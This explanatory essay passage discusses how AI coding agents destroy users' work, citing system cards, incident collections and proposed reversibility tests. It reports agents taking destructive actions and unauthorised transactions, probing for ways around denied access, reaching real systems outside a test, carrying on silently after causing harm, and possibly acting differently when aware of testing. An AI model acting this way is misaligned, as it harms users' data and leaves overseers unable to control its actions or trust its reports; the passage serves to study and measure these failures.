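OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made while they worked. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI reports that scores on its test for avoiding accidental destruction of users' work, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.90 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did much worse when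 it had to undo its own changes after a long session and keep the user's, scoring 0.52 for a perfect reversal and 0.57 for preserving the user's work.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra instructions to be cautious and trained the model to avoid overwriting data without them. On a test of avoidance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when the task also had to be done correctly. The combined score is more informative because an agent can score well on avoidance alone by doing nothing.

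OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When the models had a policy on when to ask for confirmation, both rates were 0.0%, but Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the cases that tested for them.

These rates come from deliberately difficult tests, so they don't measure how often ordinary users lose data. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harms could not be repaired, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. People rarely report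 sessions that go well, so these figures are shares of reported harm, not rates per session.

Designers can build some of the missing resets into the software. Zhong and colleagues' file system holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate stayed at 99%. Such protection covers only what the system has saved, so it can't make a leaked password secret again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found in experiments with files and databases that recovery depended on the state captured beforehand and on later changes.

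### Ignorance, goals and containment

Only some of these failures concern exploration. An agent that cancels the first of two reservations has failed to gather information before an irreversible step. Some coding agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) made the same mistake, and removed the wrong file because they had not checked which other files depended on it. An agent with a better method of exploration would check or ask before acting.

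Other agents have evidence about what they are allowed to do and act against it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent met a barrier such as a denied access request. GPT-5.6 Sol saw the barrier and looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. In those runs, the agent gave too much weight to completing the task. This is a fault in its goals, and more thorough exploration could make the consequences worse.

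In 2026, agents under test also reached real systems outside the test, including those of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges the incident in its system card. OpenAI also paused a large training run and restarted it only after new safety and security requirements were in place.

That incident is weak evidence about exploration, because it also involved the agents' goals and the barriers around them. But it is directly relevant to recovery, because restarting a test restores only what is inside the test. If an agent can act outside it, the developers no longer have the resets that their training method relies on.

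### How to find out whether training with resets carries over

An agent can carry a lesson from a setting where mistakes do little harm into one where they do more. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete one file from a development machine without asking for confirmation. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, even for irreversible steps. Training with constant resets might teach a similar lesson, but we cannot tell from the rates above whether it does, because the tests did not vary how the models were trained.

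A direct test would train one copy of a model with a fresh environment for every task and another with files and accounts where damage persists from task to task. Both copies would then face the same irreversible choices. Each test should have two versions that differ only in whether the agent can undo the action, like Shaik and Venkataraman's tables with and without a shelf. An agent that acts equally often in both versions has not learned to take irreversibility into account. Zhao and colleagues tried something close to this with 13 earlier agents. Those that had held back acted more often when they could undo the action, so they were somewhat sensitive to reversibility. But 11 of the 12 that acted despite a count of two told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

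To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate of irreversible errors is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without an error. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, an agent that faces 100 choices a day like those tested would make an irreversible error every ten days on average. Testers should therefore also follow agents through long periods without resets and record whether the rate falls fast enough with experience that they might never have an accident.

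Such tests don't have to put real data at risk. OpenAI checked GPT-5.5 on records of the company's own coding work, using a simulator that imitated the responses of live tools. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it was right only 52.5% of the time, close to chance. Agents may still behave differently if they realise they are in a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its own results for Astra.
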